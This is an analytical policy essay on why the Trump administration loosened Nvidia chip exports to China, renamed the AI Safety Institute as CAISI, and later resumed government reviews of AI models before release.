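In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban for the next three months. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within Biden's limits. The H20 is fairly slow at training new models but good at inference, which means running a trained model. Biden's officials had not banned it, though they maintain that they would have eventually, according to The Wire China.

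The administration next withdrew the diffusion rule. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May. A week before that date, Sacks posted on X that the United States had to scrap the rule to win the AI race. He supported "aggressive steps" against smuggling to China but didn't want those steps to prevent legitimate sales to everyone else. Commerce announced the withdrawal five days later. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the rule was not worth replacing and would have stymied AI worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

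Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. During his tour of the Gulf, Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state. The United States and the United Arab Emirates also announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. A preliminary agreement would reportedly have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That was many times the diffusion rule's basic limit for the country, so the agreement would have required very large exceptions.

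In July the administration quietly reversed the H20 decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounted in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. An anonymous official told The Wire China that the new policy was still stricter than Biden's because the H20 now needed a licence. The rule was stricter, but a licence requirement restricts very little if the government grants the licences.

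The 15 percent payment came afterwards, in August. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company might ship some H20s without paying. The administration had not yet written the payment into a formal rule.

In July Trump also signed an order directing the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. Groups of companies could use the programme to offer foreign customers a complete package, from chips and data storage to models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The order left existing export controls in place, but it showed that the government now wanted as many countries as possible to use American AI, whereas the diffusion rule had rationed the chips.

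The biggest change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Chris McGuire, who helped design Biden's controls, explained why this mattered at a briefing the next day, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available in China and nine times above the limit in the export controls. According to its published plans, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would not have an equivalent until 2028.

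The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow H200 sales to China case by case. The government would take 25 percent of the price. According to Brookings, Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and it had to check who the buyers were. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government had Nvidia route them through the United States and charged an import tariff. It probably did this because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

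### From approval to a new ban

Very few H200s reached China at first, and by the summer Beijing was the main obstacle. Commerce cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them in May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". China issued its first import licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. China's government wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they were short of computing power.

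Meanwhile, Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In July, the administration also made it easier to export AI chips to the Emirates.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to late October, then stopped. Kress announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

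Politics in Washington had also changed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned the week before Kress's announcement, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a consensus was developing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

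On 16 November the administration tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies getting advanced chips through data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping, China's president, so he evidently thought he could risk annoying Beijing, or that he had to avoid annoying Congress.

As of early December 2026, Commerce still considers licences to export H200 chips to China case by case, although Nvidia is shipping none there. Trump has refused to allow sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and Congress is close to writing that refusal into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act. One would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and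 give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other two would require companies to track exported chips and would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

### The argument from doubts about AGI

Hashim (2025) argued in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that beliefs about AI explain the loosening. He was writing in August 2025, just after the news of the 15 percent payment. He thought Trump's love of a deal was part of the reason, but that Sacks's influence was perhaps more important. He argued that Sacks clearly did not expect transformative AI any time soon. If Sacks was right, the controls might not make much sense, because the economic case for them was weak, but selling the chips could let China win the race to AGI if he was wrong.

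An example with invented numbers shows how the belief could matter. Suppose an official thinks a year of chip sales to China is worth $15 billion to the United States. The official also thinks that, if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, the chips would raise China's chance of getting it first by one percentage point, and that coming second would cost the United States $10 trillion. If transformative AI does arrive that soon, the expected loss from the sales is $100 billion, so they are worth the risk only if the chance of that happening is below 15 percent. The official should therefore allow the sales if they put that chance at 3 percent, but not if they put it at 30 percent.

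The answer depends just as much on how useful the chips are to China. If the chips would raise China's chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is at most $10 billion, and the official should sell even if certain that transformative AI is about to arrive. So people who expect AGI soon can still support the sales if they think China has good alternatives. Hashim had some evidence that China lacked them, because Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his problem and that money never had been.

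An official who doubts AGI can still support the controls to keep good chips from China's army, as many did in 2022. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that this reason was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves", because the army would get the computing power it wanted whether or not Nvidia sold H20s in China. He thought the controls were really about economic competition. If Ball is right, someone who doubts AGI loses the best remaining reason to keep the controls, which strengthens Hashim's argument. Ball's claim is doubtful for the H200, though, because that chip is much better than the H20 and an army planning to use a lot of AI would benefit from a larger national supply of computing power.

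A February 2026 Brookings commentary accepted that the case for the toughest controls depends on expecting superintelligence, and used this to defend the loosening. It argued that AI progress had plateaued. Simply making models bigger "seems to have hit a wall", and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Future gains would come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding and legal tools. In that case, strict controls would deprive American companies of their largest foreign market without protecting a decisive lead.

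AI continued to progress in software and mathematics during 2026, so the plateau that the Brookings commentary cited as evidence against near-term superintelligence has not happened. This progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, but by the commentary's reasoning, the government should now be more reluctant to allow chip exports.

Brookings also made a better argument, which does not depend on a plateau. Chinese companies had built strong models despite the controls, and one of them, Zhipu, had built its GLM-5 model entirely with Chinese chips. If the controls weren't stopping China, there was less to lose by relaxing them. But Sullivan, who had overseen the controls, told the *New York Times* that the H200 decision was "nuts".

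Neither article is good evidence of why Trump's government made the decision. Brookings was explaining why it might be right, and those reasons may not have been the government's. Hashim inferred Sacks's influence from Sacks's public views and position. When the writer Claire Berlinski shared Hashim's article, she agreed that Sacks had probably influenced Trump but thought his influence hardly mattered, because she believed the decision also appealed to Trump's greed and exploited his ignorance.

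### Winning by market share

Sacks and Krishnan's theory of competition with China made exports look desirable. In September 2025, Krishnan told an Axios conference that the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring market share in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, although nobody has a reliable count for Chinese systems.

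Like Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American technology, this definition makes much more sense in a slow race than in a fast one. But a former venture capitalist could adopt it without ever having thought about timelines, since investors routinely judge companies by market share.

Dario Amodei, speaking at the same conference, objected that selling chips to China defeats the purpose because Chinese companies use them to improve Chinese models. McGuire refined the objection in December. He agreed with Sacks that the United States should spread its technology widely, but he took that to mean American chips in American data centres running American models. Nvidia's sales in China put American chips in Alibaba's data centres to run DeepSeek's models, which China can then offer to the rest of the world. By Krishnan's measure, the United States could therefore gain share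 in chips while losing it in models and cloud computing.

McGuire's colleague Jessica Brandt suggested renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips. The United States could then cut off access at any time, and American cloud companies would earn money along with Nvidia. An administration interested only in market share should have found this attractive. It should also have avoided taking a cut of Nvidia's sales, because, as Axios pointed out, the cut leaves American companies with less money to build with. The Trump administration took the cut, so market share was probably not its only aim.

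Krishnan also gave a reason for the sales that does not depend on any view about AGI. He argued that Nvidia's sales in China replace sales that Huawei might otherwise have made, and Huawei needs the revenue to develop better chips. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion rule at the Pentagon, replied at the December briefing that this idea had failed "in every other economic product category" for decades. China subsidises its own companies until they can compete, regardless of what foreign companies sell there.

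The argument that exports would take customers from Huawei seemed to worry Beijing, which in September 2025 told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and a year later restricted the H200. Those decisions also weakened the argument, since US chips can't win those customers if China's government keeps the chips out.

Sacks and Lutnick disagreed about how strong Huawei was. In June 2025 Lutnick told Congress that China would make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed. In August Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Both men supported the H20 sales. Since they defended the same decision with nearly opposite claims, they probably supported it for other reasons, or at least one of them did.

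### Huang's lobbying

The most obvious alternative explanation is lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He "successfully persuaded Mr. Trump" to lift the H20 ban, according to The Washington Times (2025). Phenomenal World also credited his personal lobbying, and added that when the government asked for public comments as recently as March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI chips. Huang argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips.

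Trump's words are the best evidence that Huang influenced him. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded very much like Nvidia's private talking points. When reporters asked about Huang's wish to sell a weaker version of a newer chip, Trump said Huang was coming to see him again about it. The H200 decision also followed months of lobbying by Huang.

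Trump and Huang stayed close. Huang testified in December 2026 that Trump had called him twice during his short absence from Nvidia and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The White House had supported Nvidia a year earlier, when the company got Congress to drop a bill restricting its exports. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

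Huang's argument closely resembles Krishnan's. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". That argument doesn't require a prediction of when AGI will arrive. The similarity makes it hard to tell whether Huang persuaded Trump's advisers, they already agreed with him, or he bypassed them. He may well have bypassed them on the 15 percent payment, since White House technology staff reportedly never vetted it.

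Nvidia had lobbied Biden's government too, without much success. In 2023 Biden's officials banned exports of the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China. Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. A former senior Commerce official thought the company might have had more say over the limits "with a different approach". So lobbying alone doesn't fully explain why Trump loosened the controls. He was either easier to persuade than Biden or had fewer people around him arguing for them.

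### Rare earths, revenue and the Gulf

China's control of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products, gave Trump a reason to avoid a confrontation. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, described the sequence at the December 2025 briefing. Early in the term, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to about 140 percent. China responded by restricting rare earths, and the administration backed down because it feared serious damage to American industry. China tried restrictions again in the autumn, shortly before Trump met Xi in South Korea, and the administration softened its position further.

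The US government traded at least one export control for rare earths. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. Lutnick said publicly at the time that the H20 decision was part of the same agreement.

Doshi disagreed. He said China had not asked for the H20, and that its government had thanked the United States for an unprompted gesture. He said the H200 was not part of an exchange either, since Trump approved it weeks after he and Xi had settled their main bargain over soybeans and minerals. Doshi attributed the H200 decision largely to lobbying inside and outside the administration. He may be right that there was no exchange, but his own account suggests that rare earths still mattered. The administration may have made concessions without being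 asked because it feared further Chinese restrictions.

The administration's treatment of Chinese companies can also be explained without reference to its views on AGI. By July 2026, Commerce had gone nine months without adding a Chinese company to its main export blacklist, the longest gap in more than a decade. Two people told Reuters that it had held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Many of those companies had little to do with advanced AI.

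Revenue is a weaker explanation. Hashim calculated that $15 billion in Nvidia H20 sales to China would bring the government $2.25 billion. The federal government spends that much in about three hours. The 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of sales in autumn 2026 would have brought in about $600 million. Trump may have enjoyed winning the payments more than he needed the money. Matthew Pottinger, his former deputy national security adviser, complained in an article with Liza Tobin that the H20 deal "effectively monetizes what was supposed to be a national security restriction". But the payment came a month after the promise of licences, so it can hardly be the reason for the July decision unless the two sides had discussed it earlier.

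Gulf money could help explain the end of the diffusion rule, but not the sales to China. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were offering to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, and the rule limited the chips they wanted in return. An official who expected AGI soon might have welcomed their money and cheap energy as a way to build data centres faster, or might have refused to put so much computing power in countries that could pass chips to China. The Gulf deals are therefore weak evidence of what anyone in the White House believed about AGI.

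### April and July 2025 compared

The H20 is the best test of these explanations because the government banned its export and lifted the ban within three months. Trump, Lutnick, Sacks and Krishnan were in office for both decisions.

| Possible cause | April 2025 | July 2025 | Could it explain the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's and Krishnan's doubts about AGI | Probably present | Present | Not alone |
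| Huang's lobbying of Trump | Had not prevented the ban | Had persuaded Trump | Yes |
| Rare earths and trade | Tariffs rising, China starting its restrictions | Truce, China resuming some sales | Yes |
| Technology staff at the National Security Council | Head dismissed | Directorate closed | Partly |
| Payment to the government | None | None until August | Probably not |
| Competition from Huawei | China short of chips | China still short of chips | Probably not |

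The comparison suggests that trade and lobbying are the likelier explanations for Trump's reversal. Both had changed considerably by July, and each gave him a reason to loosen chip exports. They may also have reinforced each other, since Huang was arguing for a concession just when Trump wanted to ease trade tensions.

The staff changes probably mattered too. In April Trump dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed his directorate, which had done much to design the chip controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team working on supply chains. Commerce's export bureau lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". These departures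 left fewer people to argue against selling H20s, though they don't explain why anyone wanted to sell them.

Doubts about AGI can't explain the reversal by themselves, because they already existed when the government imposed the ban in April. Either Sacks accepted the ban, so his doubts were compatible with strict controls, or he opposed it and lost, so his influence was limited. He and Krishnan may have become more sceptical between April and July, but there is no good evidence of that, and GPT-5, which they later cited as proof that their doubts were right, did not come out until August.

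Doubts about AGI that stayed the same can't explain why the policy changed when it did, but they might help explain why lobbying and trade pressure worked on Trump's government after failing on Biden's. China had restricted important minerals in response to Biden's controls too, and he kept the controls. However, the pressure was stronger in 2025, and Trump has always been keener on deals than Biden was, so the comparison between presidents is much weaker evidence about the effect of these doubts than the comparison between April and July.

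### Doubts that removed an objection

Doubts about AGI probably played a modest role. Trump wanted to sell the chips for other reasons, and his advisers' scepticism removed an objection that might have stopped him. Sullivan and his staff would have warned Biden that the sales could help China build transformative AI first. Under Trump, the adviser responsible for AI thought this danger was overhyped, and the office most likely to disagree with him had closed.

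This explanation fits the events of April and July, since the doubts could have existed all along and mattered only once Trump had a reason to sell. But it is hard to distinguish from the view that beliefs about AGI made no difference. If nobody in the room raised the danger, that could be because they didn't believe in it, because the people who did had been fired, or because Trump and Huang settled the matter between themselves.

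Internal papers would help most in working out what role doubts about AGI played. If the doubts drove the policy, the papers should show advisers recommending sales on those grounds before Huang won Trump over. If the doubts only removed an objection to sales, the papers should show someone warning about China's progress towards powerful AI and someone else replying that it was a long way off. If the doubts were irrelevant, advisers would have discussed magnets, jobs and Huawei without mentioning the future of AI. Congress may find some of this out. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said a main question was "why our government let him [Huang] do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

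Ball is the closest example of an administration official who expected AGI soon and supported the sales anyway. His openness to some chip sales suggests that officials did not strictly need to doubt AGI to support them. But he left the administration in August 2025, before the H200 decision, and he did not decide which chips China could buy.

Some objections to selling chips to China survived. Trump approved the H200 but held back Blackwell, the better chip, and Kratsios had said in July 2025 that the highest-end chips should stay out of China. In November 2026 Trump told Fox News that he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years "because they'll have something else" by then (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). Later that month he repeated that China should not have Blackwell chips, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

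Selling older chips makes sense if the aim is to stay one generation ahead indefinitely, as a country might when it sells last year's fighter jet. Someone who expected AGI by 2029 would worry more about the total computing power China could assemble before then, and a large number of older chips can provide a lot of it. Trump's rule is consistent with either doubting AGI or never having considered it.

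Events in 2026 give some further evidence that a lack of fear about powerful AI does not explain the chip sales. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model convinced much of the government that frontier AI could be dangerous, and officials began reviewing new models before release. Commerce still cleared about ten Chinese buyers in May and at least three more by mid-July, and loosened the controls on the Emirates. Officials may have seen Mythos as a hacking problem with little bearing on who reaches AGI first. The administration tightened the chip rules only in November, after the scandal over Huang had turned Congress against the sales.

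## Why the AI Safety Institute was renamed and redirected

Trump improvised much of his chip policy, but he had promised to revoke Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, more than a year before he returned to office. That order was the basis for much of AISI's work. The promise makes it harder to attribute the change to Sacks and Krishnan's doubts about AGI, because Trump did not choose them as advisers until December 2024.

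### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned discrimination, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its rules for developers applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and using deception to evade human control, which is the only one of the three mainly associated with very advanced AI.

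Companies building such models had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until the government wrote guidance on these tests, they had to include results from any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software, influence events or copy itself. The order gave the government no power to stop a release.

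Biden set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, or 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size could finish a 10^26-operation training run in just under twelve days. The government would therefore know who was training the biggest models and where others could train them.

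Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, said in July 2024 in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that most models on the market had been trained with up to about 10^25 operations. The reporting threshold in Biden's order was aimed at the next generation of models. When Kelly spoke, nine months after Biden signed the order, Commerce had still not finished the detailed reporting rules.

### What AISI did

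Commerce put AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Kelly came from the White House, where she had helped write the order. In April 2024 Raimondo added five more leaders. The best known was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety. He had run OpenAI's work on alignment (making language models do what people intend) and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, according to FedScoop. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) described him as an AI "doomer" because he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50 percent. That estimate concerns how dangerous AI is, not when AGI will arrive.

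AISI tested models, wrote guidance and researched basic questions, such as why models produce the outputs they do, but it was not a regulator. Its draft guidance on preventing misuse had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all of which companies could ignore. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give AISI access to major new models before and after release, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced.

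AISI and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The o1 results, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, were not alarming. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 14 for the best older model. In biology, it did about as well as the older models.

AISI also asked o1 to improve other machine learning models. On a scale where 100 percent is the best human result, o1 averaged 48 percent and the best older model 49 percent. The test was a crude measure of how well AI could do AI research, the ability a rapid takeoff depends on. The testers had limited time, and o1 had trouble using the software tools they gave it, so NIST called the findings preliminary.

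### What its founders expected

Kelly argued that the government needed its own testers because AI was developing so fast. She said the pace was "likely to continue" and that even developers kept being surprised by what new models could do. Smaller models were also improving, so she did not want AISI to look only at models above the 10^26 threshold. Her argument was close to the assumption in the October 2024 memorandum, and it did not depend on when AGI would arrive. The executive order was similarly cautious and directed the Energy Department to build tests that could handle "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could already do.

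Buchanan told Klein that Biden's team was building a foundation for a technology that would arrive after they left office, and that AISI was meant to help their successors manage it. Given his forecast, he probably thought of AISI partly as preparation for something close to AGI.

But Kelly and Raimondo also made a commercial case for AISI. Kelly said that safety creates trust, and that people adopt products they trust. An administration with no opinion about AGI might not have hired Christiano, but it could have founded AISI for that commercial reason.

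### From a campaign promise to a new name

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform the following July, which called Biden's order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform's two sentences on AI mention neither AGI nor AISI. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, saw the promise as an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree.

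Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 with an order that rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his AI order. The opening of the new order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cites inflation, diversity programmes and open borders as reasons for the rescissions. None of the stated reasons concerned when AGI might arrive.

Three days later Trump signed a separate order on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told three officials, including Sacks, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Fortune (2025) quoted Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said agencies had already frozen that work and called the new order a placeholder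 until the administration had a full strategy.

AISI survived because Biden's order had given tasks to Commerce and NIST without creating the institute by name. Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He then promised that AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao, who writes about AI policy at Harvard, called this language somewhat contradictory (2025). It is also an odd description of AISI, which had no power to censor or regulate.

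### The two lists of duties

Lutnick published a list of CAISI's duties with his statement. The table compares those duties with the work AISI was doing by the end of 2024.

| Area | AISI | CAISI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tests and guidance | Tests and guidance | Kept |
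| AI's ability to develop AI | Tests | Not listed | Dropped from the list |
| AI-generated images, audio and text | Guidance on labelling and detection | Not listed | Dropped from the list |
| Research | Science of AI safety, including how models work | Measuring and improving security; "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Narrowed |
| Outside partners | Consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil society groups | Industry's main contact in government | Narrowed |
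| Foreign AI | Not a main task | Assess rivals' models, their spread, and hidden flaws such as backdoors | Added |
| Other governments | Network of safety institutes; compatible tests and standards | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology; seek US dominance of standards | Largely replaced |

Some of the changes are smaller than they look. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already made AISI the government's main contact for developers who wanted their models tested. Kelly, too, wanted foreign governments to adopt compatible standards so that safety rules would not hinder innovation. But she pursued this by working with other countries' institutes, whereas Lutnick told CAISI to guard against foreign governments' rules.

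Much of the interest in foreign models probably came from DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had startled American investors in January 2025. Trump called it "a very good development", as the Internet Governance Project recounted, but leaders of a House committee on China wanted tighter chip controls in response. Trump and the committee leaders could both support testing Chinese models for backdoors.

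Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao saw "a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risks to speed and competition. The centre's duties suggest continuity in testing, but a deeper change in research and foreign policy. They show only what the centre was meant to do. Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director after three months. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

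### The administration's own reasons

Trump's officials had a better case about censorship than Lutnick made in his statement, though it applies more to Biden's order than to AISI. The order defined red-teaming to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and it listed disinformation among AI's dangers. A conservative could reasonably worry that officials would decide which political answers counted as harmful. Voluntary guidance can also put pressure on companies. At CSIS, Kelly agreed that a bank's technology chief might ask an AI supplier whether it followed AISI's recommendations. But the tests AISI published covered hacking, biology and software engineering, which have little to do with political speech.

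The administration also objected to the burden on companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's requirements "onerous and unnecessary government control". Platformer noted that Vance, in his Paris speech, suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

This burden barely existed for most small companies. The law firm Covington (2023) concluded that the reporting requirements might not affect the majority of AI systems. At 2024 prices for rented chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost very roughly $100 million, far more than most startups could afford. The biology threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations. A run of that size would have cost something like $100,000, so a small biotechnology company could have had to report to the government. As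 chips got cheaper, fixed thresholds would also have covered more companies each year unless Commerce raised them. An administration worried only about small firms could have fixed both problems by raising the two thresholds.

Winning the race with China was the broadest reason. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order from December 2025, Trump described Biden's order as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". It is hard to believe that a reporting requirement was meant to do that. American companies released o1 and many other models while Biden's order was in force, and AISI finished testing o1 without any obvious delay.

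Companies had a better reason to worry about future regulation. Buchanan told Klein that the new administration would have to decide how to regulate the technology as it arrived. A government that already collects test results can later require good ones. Anyone who thought such rules would slow American companies had a reason to stop the process early, especially if AGI was close and China might develop it first.

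### Whether doubts about AGI mattered

The repeal of Biden's AI order is easier to explain. Trump promised it a year before he chose Sacks and Krishnan, and Republicans explained it in terms of free speech, innovation and left-wing ideas. Advisers can influence a candidate before they have a job, but neither the rally speech nor the platform contains an argument about AGI that could have come from them. Trump would probably have revoked the order even if all his advisers had expected AGI by 2027.

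Trump could have repealed the sections of Biden's order on discrimination and kept the requirement to report large training runs. Officials who thought AGI was near would have had a strong reason to keep it, since they could have used the reports to learn which company was closest and how well it guarded its models. Either nobody with enough influence thought the reports were worth saving, or nobody looked closely at an order that was one of 78 being repealed. This neglect could have come from doubt about AGI or from haste.

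AISI was converted later, when Sacks and Krishnan were both in the White House. They may have influenced the decision, and their views fit the result fairly well. But Trump may have chosen advisers whose views already suited his programme. The platform promised to end Biden's "crackdown" on cryptocurrency in the paragraph just before the one on AI, and Trump then created a single job covering both subjects and gave it to Sacks, an investor who disliked regulation of either. If Trump chose his advisers this way, their views would match the policy even if Sacks's doubts about AGI had never influenced a decision, because Trump's programme would explain both.

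Doubts about AGI seem to have been common among the people Trump chose, but not a condition of the job. He brought Musk into the government despite Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI, though Musk's warnings about "woke AI" also suited the platform. Ball had published his roadmap for AI safety before he joined the White House. So Trump's team appears to have accepted people who took very powerful AI seriously, as long as they were not attached to Biden's way of regulating it.

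Even when an administration picks advisers for their beliefs, those beliefs still affect policy, because the advisers decide how to pursue the administration's goals. This was largely true under Biden as well. Sullivan's staff arrived with their convictions about computing power, and Commerce knew what Christiano thought when it hired him.

If doubts about AGI affected the details, they most likely did so in one phrase of CAISI's duties. Lutnick's department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording favours present dangers over the ones that worry people who expect AGI, because testers can demonstrate that a current model finds software flaws but not that a future model will escape human control. The list also omits tests of AI's ability to develop AI, which AISI had run on o1.

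The list is consistent with a belief that a rapid takeoff was a fantasy, but also with a commerce secretary wanting tests that companies would accept and voters would understand. AISI's draft guidance had already concentrated on deliberate misuse, and the phrase "such as" left CAISI free to test for other things. Seven weeks later, the AI Action Plan called for government research into controlling AI models, so even if the list reflected doubts about AGI, not everyone in the White House shared them.

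## What the return of government model reviews in 2026 shows

In June 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity first. Within a year Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that much of the government thought it dangerous. Officials resumed planning formal reviews of new models before release. In June 2026 they also forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, which Biden's government had never done to any company.

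If Trump's officials had come to expect AGI sooner, beliefs about AGI might explain both the retreat from Biden's policies and the partial return to them. But Trump's advisers had also changed, so judging this explanation requires knowing the order of events.

### The order of events

Sacks left before the government took any public step towards new reviews. On 26 March he said he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. That status allows 130 days of work, which Sacks had spread out, according to The Daily Signal. By this account, he left because of a legal limit rather than a lost argument about AI. The limit may not be the whole explanation, because he had also just urged the United States to get out of its war with Iran, something few prominent Trump officials had done.

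Krishnan stayed three months longer. He announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Still in post |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Sacks announces his departure | Sacks and Krishnan |
| Early May | Officials discuss an order that could create a formal review of new models | Krishnan |
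| 5 May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to give CAISI early access to models | Krishnan |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Krishnan |
| 6 June | Krishnan announces his departure | Krishnan |
| 12 June | Anthropic's Fable 5 is offline after Commerce restricts access to it | Krishnan |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after working with the government | Neither |
| 4 August | The White House briefs companies on its review framework | Neither |

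The most drastic step, the action against Anthropic, came while Krishnan, a prominent AGI sceptic, was still at the White House. His presence did not prevent the reviews, whatever he thought of them.

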